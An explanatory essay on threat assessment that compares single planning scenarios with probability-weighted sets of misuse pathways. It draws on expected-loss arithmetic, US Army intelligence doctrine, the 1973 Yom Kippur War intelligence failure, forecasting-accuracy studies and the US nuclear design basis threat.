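# Single Planning Scenarios and Weighted Sets of Misuse Pathways in Threat Assessment

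## From many possible attacks to something to plan against

A threat assessment is a structured judgement of who might cause harm, how they might do it, how likely it is and how bad it would be. Armies make them before battles, and governments make them about terrorism, sabotage and epidemics. Nuclear plants need them to decide what their guards must be able to stop. More recently, companies that build advanced AI models have started making them to judge whether a model could help someone carry out an attack. In each case someone has to choose which safeguards to pay for, meaning any measures that deter an attack, make it more likely to fail or limit the damage.

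Nobody can plan against everything a hostile person might do, so assessors have to simplify, which they can do in two broad ways. They can settle on a planning scenario, which describes one event or one attacker against which to design and test the safeguards. Or they can draw up a weighted set of pathways, a list with an estimated likelihood and an estimated harm for each entry. The choice can change what people end up protecting, because the attack that looks most probable may not account for most of the harm.

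### How the possibilities multiply

A misuse pathway is one complete route from a type of actor, through the steps of an attack, to a harm. The shortest useful description names an actor, a target and a method. Suppose analysts in a hypothetical country recognise 6 types of actor, 20 kinds of target and 15 methods. That makes 6 × 20 × 15 = 1,800 pathways. If each method also has three ways of obtaining the materials and four ways of delivering the attack, there are 21,600. Many of these are absurd, such as a lone amateur shelling a naval base, but the analysts have to consider each pathway before ruling it out, and ruling out nine in ten still leaves 2,160.

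British officials have written rules for cutting such a list down. The National Security Risk Assessment is the government's ranking of the most serious risks to the country. Its method guide, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published as an exhibit, describes the exercise as "pragmatically selective". To be included, a scenario generally needs evidence of at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. An attack can instead qualify if there is credible evidence that potential perpetrators have both the intent and the capability, and that the country is vulnerable. Officials may leave a scenario out if a more likely one would have similar consequences, or if its description is too specific for them to assess. The public version of the list is now down to 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios, according to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register*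 (2026).

Merging scenarios with similar consequences makes sense for emergency response. A hospital needs much the same beds and blood whether a bomb arrived in a van or a rucksack, and the guide describes national stockpiles and expert response teams as preparation for harms that many risks share. Merging helps less with prevention, because barriers that stop a van don't stop a person carrying a rucksack. A list short enough for emergency planners may therefore omit distinctions that security planners need.

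The National Research Council reviewed the US Department of Homeland Security's models in *Evaluation of DHS Risk Analysis* (2010). It warned that long lists of speculative attacks could disrupt planning because each new entry adds assumptions and uncertainty.

### Three questions and a sum

Much of the vocabulary for doing this with numbers comes from two consultants who worked on reactor safety, Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*. They reduced a risk analysis to three questions. What can go wrong? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. The risk is then the whole set of triplets:

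R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Multiplying each probability by its damage and adding up the results gives the expected loss:

Expected loss = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + … + p_N x_N

If the probabilities are annual, the answer is an average loss per year. Engineers often define risk as this figure, and TU Delft's textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* expresses it in euros per year.

Kaplan and Garrick thought that definition misleading. A pathway with a 1 in 200 chance each year of causing 1,000 units of damage has an expected annual loss of 5, the same as a nuisance that causes exactly 5 every year, but only the first could suddenly overwhelm a country. They preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence, not probability *times* consequence, and to look at the full curve of how likely each level of damage is. Expected loss, the mean of that curve, is useful for comparing how much different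 pathways contribute to the total, but it doesn't distinguish a steady drain from a rare disaster.

The sum is also valid only if the entries do not overlap and the list is complete. Careful sorting can prevent overlap, but completeness is harder because the real list of scenarios is infinite. Kaplan and Garrick's remedy was to add a category called "other" for everything the analysts had not thought of, and to give it its own probability. They argued that there is always some evidence about that probability, because nothing in the category has happened yet, and that analysts can use Bayes' theorem (the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence) to turn that evidence into an estimate. Even so, in a later conference paper Garrick singled out incompleteness as the most prominent criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Incompleteness is a bigger problem for attacks than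 for accidents, because years without a certain kind of pipe failure are decent evidence about pipes, whereas an attacker can invent a new method at any time.

### Four things that sound alike

The *most likely scenario* is the pathway the assessors consider more probable than any other single one. It may still be improbable. For example, the leading pathway might have only a 10% chance of happening this year.

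The *worst case* is defined without regard to probability. In *The Words of Risk Analysis*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, Haugen and Rausand define it as the scenario with the highest consequence that is physically possible. It is a flawed basis for spending because, with enough imagination, one can nearly always make it worse. Haugen and Rausand use a separate term, the worst *credible* scenario, for the most damaging one that is still reasonably believable.

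The British government's *reasonable worst-case scenario* is similar to that. The method guide in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's exhibit asks for a "challenging yet plausible" version of each risk, and the UK government now describes it as the worst plausible version after excluding highly unlikely extremes. Part of its purpose is consistency, so that nobody compares the best case of one risk with the worst case of another. The UK government's *Health Security Risk Assessment* (2025), which uses the same method for health hazards, warns that these scenarios do not predict what is most likely to happen. The resulting scenario depends on where the assessors draw the line between severe and implausible.

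A *capability profile* describes an attacker rather than an event. It specifies the number of people, their equipment and their skills, but not their route in. One profile can therefore cover many pathways, as long as the attackers are no stronger than it assumes. The best-known example is the design basis threat in nuclear security, the defined attacker whom a site must be able to defeat. *Security Risk Assessment* (2016), a chapter of the National Academies' study of American nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident, classes it as a deterministic method, meaning that the likelihood of an attack does not enter the calculation.

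These devices can also be part of a weighted list. Britain's register holds one reasonable worst case for each risk, scores each case for likelihood and impact, and plots them all on one chart. Together, the cases are closer to a weighted set than to a single scenario, though the register uses broad bands instead of exact probabilities.

### What the weights add

To see the difference, suppose a country faces only three pathways. Loss can be measured in lives or in millions of pounds, as long as the unit stays the same.

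| Pathway | Annual probability | Loss if it happens | Expected loss per year | Share of expected attacks | Share of expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 10 | 1 | 80% | 10% |
| B | 0.02 | 200 | 4 | 16% | 40% |
| C | 0.005 | 1,000 | 5 | 4% | 50% |
| Total | 0.125 | | 10 | 100% | 100% |

Pathway A is the most likely scenario. It accounts for four in every five expected attacks but only a tenth of the expected loss, so a planner who protects only against A leaves the other nine tenths unaddressed. C is the worst case on the list. The reasonable worst case depends on the cut-off. It is B under a rule that discards anything below 1% a year, but C under the British entry threshold of 1 in 100,000, which C easily exceeds. Planners cannot derive a capability profile from the table without knowing who is behind each pathway and what they can do.

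A planner who relied on experience would also lean towards A. Over forty years, the country should expect about four attacks of type A and fewer than one of type B, and it has about an 82% chance of never seeing C. Officials who learn from past incidents will therefore know a great deal about A, even though it contributes least to the total.

Another weakness of the label "most likely" is that it depends on how finely the analysts divide the scenarios. Suppose they split A into ten variants, one for each kind of vehicle the attacker might use, each with a probability of 0.01. B, at 0.02, is now the most likely scenario on the list, even though the threat itself has not changed. The ten variants together still contribute an expected loss of 1, so the shares of the total do not change.

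These calculations require probabilities, and good ones are scarce for deliberate attacks. The National Academies found 26 entries that referred to commercial nuclear facilities in a public database of about 140,000 terrorist incidents. With so little history, the probabilities have to come largely from expert elicitation, a formal procedure for getting estimates, with ranges, from specialists. The ranges tend to be wide. The National Research Council reported that uncertainty by a factor of 3 to 10 or more is not unusual even in mature fields such as flood and industrial risk.

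An error of that size could reverse the ranking of B and C. If the true probability of C were a tenth of the estimate, its expected loss would fall from 5 to 0.5 and B would rank first. A's low rank is more secure, because A would become the largest contributor only if the analysts had overestimated both B by more than fourfold and C by more than fivefold. That could happen if the same experts supplied both figures and tended to exaggerate. The National Academies accordingly say that likelihood estimates may be used to rank scenarios if the uncertainties are small or uncorrelated.

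Reporting a figure to two decimal places can hide how uncertain it is. The National Research Council saw a demonstration, with made-up data for downtown Chicago, in which new protective measures raised a regional index from 52.48 to 68.78, supposedly "a 31.06 percent decrease in vulnerability". The committee pointed out that errors of 20% either way in the two figures could reverse their order.

Unlike floods, attackers react to safeguards. A common formula in homeland security multiplies threat (the chance that someone attempts the attack), vulnerability (the chance that the attempt succeeds) and consequence. The council accepted these components as sensible but rejected simply multiplying them to calculate terrorism risk, because they are not independent. Guarding one target well lowers its vulnerability, but it may also reduce the number of people who try to attack it, and some of them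 may switch to another pathway, which is called displacement. The probabilities in a table like the one above therefore hold only for the safeguards in place when they were written down. A single planning scenario has the same problem, but readers can't see it there because the scenario has no second row where the displaced attack could appear.

The National Academies conceded that the list of attacks would probably be incomplete and the likelihoods subjective, but still judged risk assessment more rigorous and more transparent than the design basis threat. The case for its transparency is strong. Someone who thinks 0.005 is too high for C can put in another figure and see what changes, whereas a plan built around A does not state its assumption that C is not worth planning for. The numbers may still not be good enough to guide spending, and even perfect numbers would not determine the best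 way to divide a budget, which also depends on what each safeguard costs and how much it achieves.

Real assessments rarely include the full table. An army, a regulator or an AI company usually leaves a record of the scenario it chose or the scores it assigned, and some record of what it then built, bought or restricted. With these records, we can ask how the assessors in each of the following cases chose the scenario or set the weights, and which safeguards that choice favoured.

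## Military intelligence and the enemy's most likely course of action

A military staff planning an operation has to work out what the enemy will do, often within hours. The U.S. Army manual *Intelligence Preparation of the Battlefield* (2019, revised 2021) gives a procedure that starts with every plan open to the enemy and, when time is short, ends with only the most likely and the most dangerous. The Army calls each such plan a threat course of action, the military counterpart of a misuse pathway.

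### How a staff arrives at two enemy plans

Analysts start from the enemy's probable objective and list the functions any force would have to perform to reach it. One part of the force takes the decisive action, such as seizing a city, while others make that possible by breaching obstacles, pinning down reserves or keeping watch. These functions are much the same everywhere, but the means vary a great deal, so an infantry platoon with thermal sensors might keep watch in one battle and a civilian with a mobile phone in another. The analysts then match the functions to the forces the enemy actually has to produce candidate courses of action.

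Each candidate must pass five tests, which the Army also applies to its own plans. It must be feasible with the enemy's resources, acceptable in its likely losses and risks, suitable for achieving the objective, distinguishable from the other candidates, and complete, answering who, what, when, where, how and why. Requiring candidates to be distinguishable helps prevent analysts from splitting one attack into ten small variants and so pushing it down the ranking. Acceptability is harder to judge, because analysts must decide what risks another commander would run. Under the manual's working assumption, enemies generally prefer the greatest advantage for the least risk, though they may accept more risk to reach the result they want.

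The staff then ranks the remaining courses from most to least likely. It separately identifies the most dangerous course, the one that most threatens its own side's chosen plan, so changing the plan can change which course is most dangerous. The same course can be both the most likely and the most dangerous. The ranking doesn't require probabilities, so it doesn't show how much more likely the top course is than the others.

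The manual illustrates this with *The Defence of Duffer's Drift*, Ernest Swinton's instructional story set in the Boer War. A Boer intelligence officer lists the ways a British lieutenant with 50 men could defend a river crossing. The lieutenant might leave it unguarded until the next day, dig in beside it, fortify a village that overlooks it, or occupy the riverbed. The officer ranks the riverbed last because it goes against all British doctrine, but keeps it on the list because it would be so dangerous to the Boers. He recommends scouting both the riverbed and the village.

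The commander optimises the plan against the most likely course, so that course most influences where the troops and guns go. The plan addresses the most dangerous course through contingency options, such as a reserve or a prepared fallback position. The staff tests its draft plans against both, and for each enemy course it lists indicators, which are observable signs that the enemy has adopted or rejected it. The manual requires at least two enemy courses because nobody can predict which one the enemy will choose, and there is rarely time to develop them all in detail.

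Planning against two courses of action is better than planning against one, but it can still miss a course that lies between them. Given the three pathways in the earlier table, a hurried staff would plan for A and C and leave out B, which accounts for 40% of the expected loss. Armies can partly compensate because a mobile reserve meant for one surprise may be able to meet another. The fences and walls of a nuclear site, built to stop a fixed attacker profile, are less adaptable.

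### What Israeli intelligence assumed in 1973

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on 6 October 1973, the Jewish holy day of Yom Kippur. The war killed 2,688 Israeli soldiers, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission*. The Israeli cabinet set up an inquiry under Supreme Court president Shimon Agranat into why the attack had come as a surprise.

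The Agranat Commission's interim report (1974) mainly blamed an assumption known as "the conception". The assumption was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep into Israel and paralyse the Israeli air force at its airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only at the same time as Egypt. Under this assumption, neither country would start a full-scale war as long as Egypt lacked that air power.

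In the American manual's terms, an Egyptian attack without those aircraft had failed the test of acceptability. That judgement was reasonable if the enemy needed to win control of the air, but an enemy with a more limited aim, or more tolerance for losses, might attack without it. The commission considered the conception obsolete by the time the war began.

The analysts interpreted the warning signs in light of what they already expected. The forces along the front lines were unprecedented in size and in how they were positioned against Israel. Military Intelligence explained the Syrian build-up as defensive and the Egyptian one as an exercise. An exercise was possible, since Egypt had held similar ones before, but exercises are also good cover for an attack. The current American manual lists extensive drills and rehearsals among the signs of an offensive, particularly against a strongly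 defended natural or man-made barrier. The Egyptians had to cross such a barrier, the Suez Canal.

The conception also limited what the analysts looked for. Eliyahu Zeira, the director of Military Intelligence, did not use additional measures that the commission thought might have revealed important information. According to The Jerusalem Post, Agranat also faulted him in a letter for not fully disclosing that Russian families were leaving Egypt and Syria. Confidence in the official estimate began to waver on the morning of 5 October, yet the summary still described the probability of war as "low", and even "lower than low". At about 4.30 the next morning, Zeira warned that war would begin at 18.00. It began at 14.00, nine and a half hours after his warning, which was too little time to call up the reserves in an orderly way.

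Israel's defence plans depended on those reserves, and on Zeira's assurance that he would always give enough warning to mobilise them. The Agranat Commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. Because the army relied on it, nobody had prepared a detailed plan for the regular forces alone to hold off a surprise attack on both fronts. The army had not worked through the enemy's most dangerous course of action, so a mistaken forecast did far more harm than it needed to.

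Even a correct estimate that the chance of war was "low" would not have settled whether to mobilise. Suppose a needless partial call-up does 1 unit of harm, and being caught without it does an extra 20. The call-up is then worthwhile if the chance of war exceeds 5%, and many people would call both 3% and 10% "low". The commission thought the chief of staff, David Elazar, should have recommended partial mobilisation at the start of that week to keep the two sides' forces in proportion. It said he should have recommended extensive mobilisation by the Friday, even if the enemy's intentions were still unclear.

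The people who could have ordered this had no competing estimate to consider. Military Intelligence was the only body in the country that evaluated intelligence, and only its view reached the cabinet. The Times of Israel's *New Yom Kippur War testimony details the failures* quotes the defence minister, Moshe Dayan, telling the commission he had never heard an estimate disputing Zeira's. The commission recommended removing Zeira and Elazar from their posts, but found that Dayan had not been obliged to order more precautions than his military advisers proposed.

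The commission had extensive evidence. It heard 58 witnesses and held 140 sessions, according to JTA's *Nation Stunned by Agranat Committee Report*. But its members knew that war had broken out, and hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. The case is also famous because the estimate failed, so it can't be used to judge how often similar reasoning has been right. It is better evidence about the missing contingency plan, since not having one would have been a weakness whatever the odds of war.

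### Scoring the evidence against rival explanations

The analysts of 1973 had heard that war was possible, but they kept fitting new reports to the explanation they already held, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, devised the analysis of competing hypotheses to counter it. The analyst draws a table with a column for each hypothesis and a row for each piece of evidence, and marks each cell as consistent or inconsistent. Evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well doesn't help distinguish them, so the analyst gives it little weight or drops it. The analyst then chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it, regardless of how much supports it, checks whether the answer would change if a key assumption were wrong, and lists future signs that would confirm or refute it.

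A simplified table for the eve of the 1973 war might look like this.

| Evidence | Exercise in Egypt, defence in Syria | Attack by both |
|---|---|---|
| Forces gathering at both fronts | Consistent | Consistent |
| Russian families leaving both countries | Inconsistent | Consistent |
| Egypt short of long-range air power | Consistent | Inconsistent, if the conception is right |

The gathering of forces fits both explanations, although its unprecedented size should have raised some doubt about an exercise. That leaves one mark against each hypothesis. An analyst who believes the conception will treat the air-power row as decisive and conclude that war is unlikely, while one who doubts it will conclude the opposite. The table helps by making the disputed assumption easy to see, but the answer still depends on that assumption.

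In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested whether the method improves judgement. Their experiment involved 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to a half-day course in the method and told them to use it. The other half had no such training and worked as they liked.

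Participants had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They received 12 pieces of evidence, such as his language, along with how common each feature was in each tribe. They also knew each tribe's share of the population, or base rate. The researchers calculated the correct answer using Bayes' theorem, which multiplies each tribe's base rate by how well the evidence fits that tribe. They assumed that the 12 items were independent.

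| Tribe | Share of population | Probability after the evidence | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Bango | 20% | 15% | 0.75 |
| Conda | 30% | 46% | 1.5 |
| Dengo | 45% | 31% | 0.7 |

The last column shows how well the evidence fits each tribe relative to the others. The evidence fits Acanda about as well as Conda, but the base rates make Conda almost six times as likely. Heuer's method gives no guidance on using base rates. Only 3 of the 25 analysts who had learned the method took base rates into account, compared with 13 of the 25 who had not.

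The two groups performed almost equally, and neither did well. Among the trained analysts, 36% chose Conda, compared with 33% of the others, when guessing would have given 25%. The trained group considered more of the evidence and paid more attention to which items could separate the tribes. Fifteen of them tested their conclusions against a change in assumptions, which only one untrained analyst did. But they were less consistent. Nine of the 25 reached a final answer that didn't match their own table, while all 16 untrained analysts whose work could be checked this way followed their own reasoning. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018), which drew on the same experiment, reported that the trained analysts' probabilities were also less coherent and marginally less accurate.

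The experiment had so few participants that it could have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points in either direction. Only five of the trained analysts followed the method's central rule, which is to count only inconsistent evidence, so the experiment tested the method more as people use it than as Heuer designed it. Dhami and colleagues argue that the method is unlikely to do better on real problems, which are messier. It may still help analysts think of a hypothesis that everybody had missed, which the experiment didn't test because participants were given all four hypotheses.

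### Whether analysts can supply usable probabilities

A weighted set of pathways needs numerical probabilities rather than phrases such as "lower than low". Intelligence analysts often resist giving numbers, but one Canadian unit did so for years. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 analysts covering the Middle East and Africa had made between March 2005 and December 2011. The analysts used a nine-point scale from 0/10 to 10/10. For example, they gave a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to launch an offensive war within six months. Two outside experts then coded what had happened.

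The researchers measured two kinds of skill. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. Calibration is the match between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies, so that about 75% of the events given a 75% chance come true. The Brier score combines them:

Brier score = average of (f − o)²

Here f is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't, so lower is better. The Canadian average was 0.074. Someone who forecast the overall frequency of the events every time would have scored 0.240.

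94% of the forecasts were on the right side of 50%. The analysts' main fault was underconfidence. Events they called likely happened more often than they predicted, and events they called unlikely happened less often. They were more cautious on difficult questions and on those that mattered more to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes suggest that this came from having to defend their forecasts to managers and other sceptical readers.

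These results come from a single unit and exclude many of its forecasts. About 16% had no number, and about 20% of those with numbers were too vague to judge clearly whether they had come true. Adding either group back with middling values made the average score only slightly worse, at 0.097 or 0.090. The numbers appeared only in internal drafts, not in the finished reports, so the study can't show whether they would have improved decisions. A follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, translated verbal forecasts such as "likely" into numbers and scored 2,013 of them. It again found very good calibration with some underconfidence, and no sign that easy topics explained the result.

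The Canadian results don't show how well analysts forecast rare attacks. The constant forecast's score of 0.240 implies that the events in the sample happened either about 40% or 60% of the time. The lowest figure on the scale above zero was 1 in 10, so an analyst could not have recorded the 1 in 200 chance of pathway C in the earlier table. Mandel and Barnes also showed that they could correct most of the underconfidence by making every forecast more extreme, which turned 9 in 10 into certainty and 1 in 10 into zero. This improves the average score, but it would be dangerous in a threat assessment because it would reduce the expected loss from a "very unlikely" war to zero.

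The Canadian results do not carry over to everyone who works in security. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 judgements by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty NATO allies and partners, and found that the officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that the bias was consistent across civilians and soldiers, and across Americans and others. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance. Much of the difference from the Canadian results may be because these officials were answering survey questions, whereas the Canadian forecasts were written by regional specialists and reviewed by their managers.

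An organisation therefore has to check its own record before it can know which way to adjust its estimates. According to *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021), most organisations don't. Even a good record may not cover the forecasts that matter most for choosing safeguards, which concern what an enemy will do if the defender strengthens one position, including whether it will attack elsewhere instead. About 15% of the judgements in the Canadian reports were conditional forecasts of this kind, and Mandel and Barnes did not score them.

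## Nuclear security and the design basis threat

Nuclear regulators set a design basis threat, which describes an attacker that plant operators must be able to defeat on any day of the year. They don't ask the operators to forecast attacks.

In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets the design basis threat for commercial power plants and some nuclear fuel factories. The Department of Energy, which is responsible for the sites that make nuclear weapons, sets its own. Kirkham and Kuperman (2013), in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*, a University of Texas working paper, found that the Department of Defense also relies on one. In other countries, national authorities set the design basis threat, and the International Atomic Energy Agency published a guide for them in 2009.

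### What the profile contains

American regulations have included design basis threats since 1979, according to the NRC. One covers sabotage that would release radiation, and the other covers theft of material that could be used in a bomb. In the text in force in July 2026, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* section gives the attackers in both nearly the same abilities. They are well trained, "willing to kill or be killed", and know which equipment to target. They may come as one group through one entrance, several groups through several entrances, or individuals. They have automatic weapons, explosives and vehicles, and someone inside the plant may pass them information, disable alarms or join the fighting. Operators generally also have to prepare for a bomb in a truck or a boat, a hostile insider and a cyberattack. The public text doesn't give the number of attackers or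 the size of the bomb.

If the guards can defeat the attacking team described in the design basis threat at every entrance, with or without inside help, the operator doesn't need to know which route the attackers would prefer or what they want. A planner who works only from capabilities can avoid judging how much risk an adversary will accept, which Israeli Military Intelligence got wrong about Egypt in 1973.

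*Nuclear Power* (2006), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes the profile as the NRC's view of what plants must always be ready to defeat. It is neither the most likely attack nor the worst possible one. A lone trespasser may well be more likely than a trained assault team, but the operator must prepare for the team, and GAO stressed that attacks larger than the profile are possible. Operators don't have to defend against an "enemy of the United States", an exemption that dates from 1967 and that NRC officials traced to fears of a Cuban attack on a plant in Florida. The NRC also left out attacks from the air because, it said, nobody could reasonably expect private guards to stop them. Because these limits reflect a division of responsibility between companies and the government, they don't show which attacks are improbable.

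### From intelligence reports to an attacker

NRC staff study intelligence reports from other agencies rather than gathering their own intelligence. The NRC's *Threat Assessment* page describes regular contact with the FBI, the CIA and others, and an annual review of whether the two profiles are still valid.

GAO examined how NRC staff prepared the April 2003 revision of the design basis threat, which followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The staff used a screening process they had begun developing in 1999. They first discarded abilities more typical of a foreign army than of a terrorist group. For each remaining ability, they considered which groups had demonstrated it and whether those groups operated in the United States or only abroad. They then recommended which abilities to include, and the NRC's five commissioners made the final decision.

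The staff had very little intelligence about nuclear plants in particular, so they worked from attacks on other targets, mostly in other countries. They based the number of attackers on the size of groups in past attacks, and the vehicle bomb on bombs that terrorists had already used. The number of attackers they chose fell within the size range of most known terrorist cells. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO that they had no information that contradicted this number, but pointed out how uncertain the size of a future attack was.

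The staff therefore used past frequencies only to estimate the size of any attacking team. Cell sizes can't predict whether an attack will happen. They may also be a poor guide to the size of a team that would attack a nuclear plant, because people planning to attack an unusually well-guarded target have a reason to recruit more help.

### Mock attacks and what a pass means

The NRC tests a site's defences with force-on-force inspections. Mock attackers, using laser equipment to simulate gunfire, try to reach a "target set", the minimum equipment that real attackers would have to disable to cause a release of radiation.

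By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and 27 had failed, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) gives these figures. Its author, Edwin Lyman, works for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns for stricter nuclear security. In 2005 Congress passed a law requiring inspections every three years, and Lyman puts the recent failure rate at 5 to 10% of plants a year.

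GAO staff watched three inspections. At one site with impressive-looking defences, attackers got into the protected area in all three mock attacks and apparently reached their targets in two. The referees were poorly trained, which left some doubt about whether the guards had stopped the attackers before they reached those targets. The owner spent $37 million on improvements, and the site passed a second inspection.

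A pass is weaker evidence of a site's security than it seems. A site that would stop four out of five attacks by the team in the profile has a 51% chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) of stopping all three mock attacks, if their results are independent. GAO also pointed out that an exercise ends as soon as the guards win. Exercises at a site with strong outer defences may therefore never test its guards inside the buildings.

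Even so, the design basis threat gives operators a clear duty and inspectors a test that a site can fail, and neither group needs to estimate the probability of an attack. To meet this duty, the four sites that GAO visited for its review added vehicle barriers, cameras, bullet-resistant posts and guards after 2003. The industry put the cost of all security improvements between September 2001 and June 2004 at more than $1.2 billion, or over $18 million a site.

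Probability matters again when someone has to decide how strong the attacker in the profile should be. Suppose a successful attack would do $100 billion of damage. On expected loss alone, spending $1.2 billion is worthwhile only if it cuts the chance of a successful attack over the life of the equipment by at least 1.2 percentage points. A regulator who requires the spending is in effect judging that it does, or that there is some other reason to spend the money, but under a design basis threat the regulator doesn't have to write that judgement down.

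### Cost and industry comment in the 2003 revision

GAO found the NRC's procedure generally logical but could not link some of the final decisions to an assessment of the threat. In January 2003 the NRC sent a draft to interested parties, including the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association. The NRC asked the industry what a private guard force could reasonably defend against, and at what cost.

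The institute objected to the proposed vehicle bomb because some sites didn't have enough land to put barriers at the necessary distance. It objected to certain weapons because defending against them would be too expensive. It also argued that both were typical of an enemy of the United States, so defending against them was the government's responsibility. The staff then reduced the bomb to the size the institute had proposed and removed several weapons. They kept one that the institute wanted removed, because terrorists had used it widely since the 1970s.

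NRC officials told GAO that the changes came from further study of the intelligence and of what defences were reasonable, not from the industry's objections. This may be true, since the staff kept analysing intelligence during the consultation, and officials said that most vehicle bombs in past attacks had been smaller than the one in the final profile. GAO therefore said only that the process created an appearance of industry influence.

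There is stronger evidence that cost influenced the commissioners' own changes. They removed two more weapons that their staff thought terrorists could plausibly use against an American plant. The commissioners gave no reason in the document recording the decision, but in their individual votes they relied on different factors, including cost and practicality. GAO recommended that the commission adopt explicit criteria for what private guards can reasonably face and have an office separate from the threat assessors collect the industry's comments.

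Cost is a legitimate consideration, since no regulator can require unlimited spending. But a reader of the finished profile can't tell whether a weapon was left out because terrorists are unlikely to use it or because equipping guards against it would be expensive. A weighted set of pathways would separate these reasons, because an attack could stay on the list, with its likelihood and harm, even if nobody paid to defend against it.

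The Department of Energy reached a different result from similar intelligence. Its profile included several weapons that the NRC's did not.

### Attackers who can choose their target

In slides for a conference talk with the same title as the working paper, Kuperman and Kirkham (2013) wrote that the NRC's design basis threat assumes about five or six attackers, compared with about 20 for the Department of Energy's and 19 on 11 September 2001. The comparison with 11 September is weaker than it looks because the 19 hijackers split into four teams of four or five. The slides also list attacks from the sea as excluded, although the regulation covers boats and waterborne bombs. Kuperman and Kirkham's broader complaint, that the design basis threat is well below the maximum credible threat, agrees with GAO's account. Government help is supposed to make up the difference, but they considered it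 illusory because a police SWAT team might take an hour and a half to arrive and attackers could start a meltdown within minutes.

Kirkham and Kuperman wanted a single threat profile for every American site where an attack could be catastrophic, whether it held a reactor or a bomb. A company running a site would defend against a smaller version of that threat, and government forces would deal with the rest. This would keep the company's limited budget from lowering the official estimate of the threat. They justified uniformity by arguing that nobody can reliably predict how the consequences of attacks would compare across sites, but their own paper gives some reason to think that the consequences differ. It cites an estimate that even a bomb that largely failed could kill 10,000 people in a financial district, and notes that terrorists could set off a bomb anywhere, whereas the damage from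 a sabotaged reactor would be concentrated in one region.

They also criticised the design basis threat for treating the attacker as fixed. An alternative from game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others do, is to make every target equally unattractive. The attacker's expected payoff from a target depends on the chance of success, the consequences and how much the attacker values those consequences. Suppose that attackers value success at target X at 100 and success at target Y at 40, and have a 50% chance at either. Their expected payoff is 50 at X and 20 at Y, so they choose X. If better guarding cuts their chance at X to 20%, both payoffs are 20. Spending more on X alone would then send them to Y. An operator who has to defeat the same attacking team regardless of what happens at other sites cannot find the point where the targets are equally unattractive.

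Kuperman and Kirkham nevertheless doubted that game theory would do better in practice. Defenders can't easily find out what attackers value, and attackers may not know how well defended each target is. One authority would have to coordinate the defence of every attractive target in the country, nuclear or not, and leave some sites lightly guarded because it believed that capable attackers weren't interested in them. If that belief were wrong, an attack on one of those sites could cost far more than the lighter guarding had saved.

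### What the National Academies advised

At the request of Congress, the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration asked the National Academies whether risk-based methods, including probabilistic ones, could improve on its design basis threat. Their 2011 report found that the existing approach did not deal adequately with how safeguards affect one another or with how the department would work with outside organisations during an attack. It also found that the scenarios used to design and test security did not cover all possible attacks.

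The 2011 committee was still wary of replacing the profile with probabilities. The National Academies recounted in 2016 that the committee had reservations about quantifying the risk, mainly because it was hard to define the strategies attackers might use and their chances of success. But the committee thought the structured reasoning behind risk assessment could help people examine a security system as a whole.

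The 2016 committee, which studied commercial plants, was more hopeful. It advised the NRC and the industry to look for a broader range of attacks, allow for attackers who adapt, and estimate the consequences. As a trial, it wanted the NRC to sponsor a security risk assessment of spent fuel storage, with independent review. It compared security risk assessment to reactor safety in the early 1970s, when sceptics thought that estimating the likelihood of accidents wasn't feasible. The comparison is encouraging only up to a point, because engineers improved their accident estimates partly by counting equipment failures, and equipment doesn't adapt as attackers can.

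Part of the method avoids that problem by starting from the assumption that an attack has begun. The committee recommended event trees, branching diagrams of successive steps in which every branch has a probability. Suppose that sensors detect 90% of attacking teams at the fence, and that guards stop 90% of those they detect but only 40% of the others. The chance that a team reaches vital equipment is then:

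0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.15

If emergency cooling prevents a release in half of those cases, the chance of a release is 7.5%. Better sensors that halve the number of undetected teams would lower it to 6.25%. Improving the cooling instead, so that it works three times in four, would lower it to 3.75%. The operator can therefore compare the two improvements without knowing how likely an attack is, but needs that probability to decide whether either is worth the money.

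The industry had already tried something similar, working through a range of attacks at every American plant with support from the Department of Homeland Security. According to the 2016 report, the main lessons were that the most important scenarios differed from site to site, that meeting the design basis threat didn't necessarily make the risk negligible, and that modest changes could make plants harder to damage. These findings support using risk assessment alongside the design basis threat, though the committee gives no details of the attacks that were studied.

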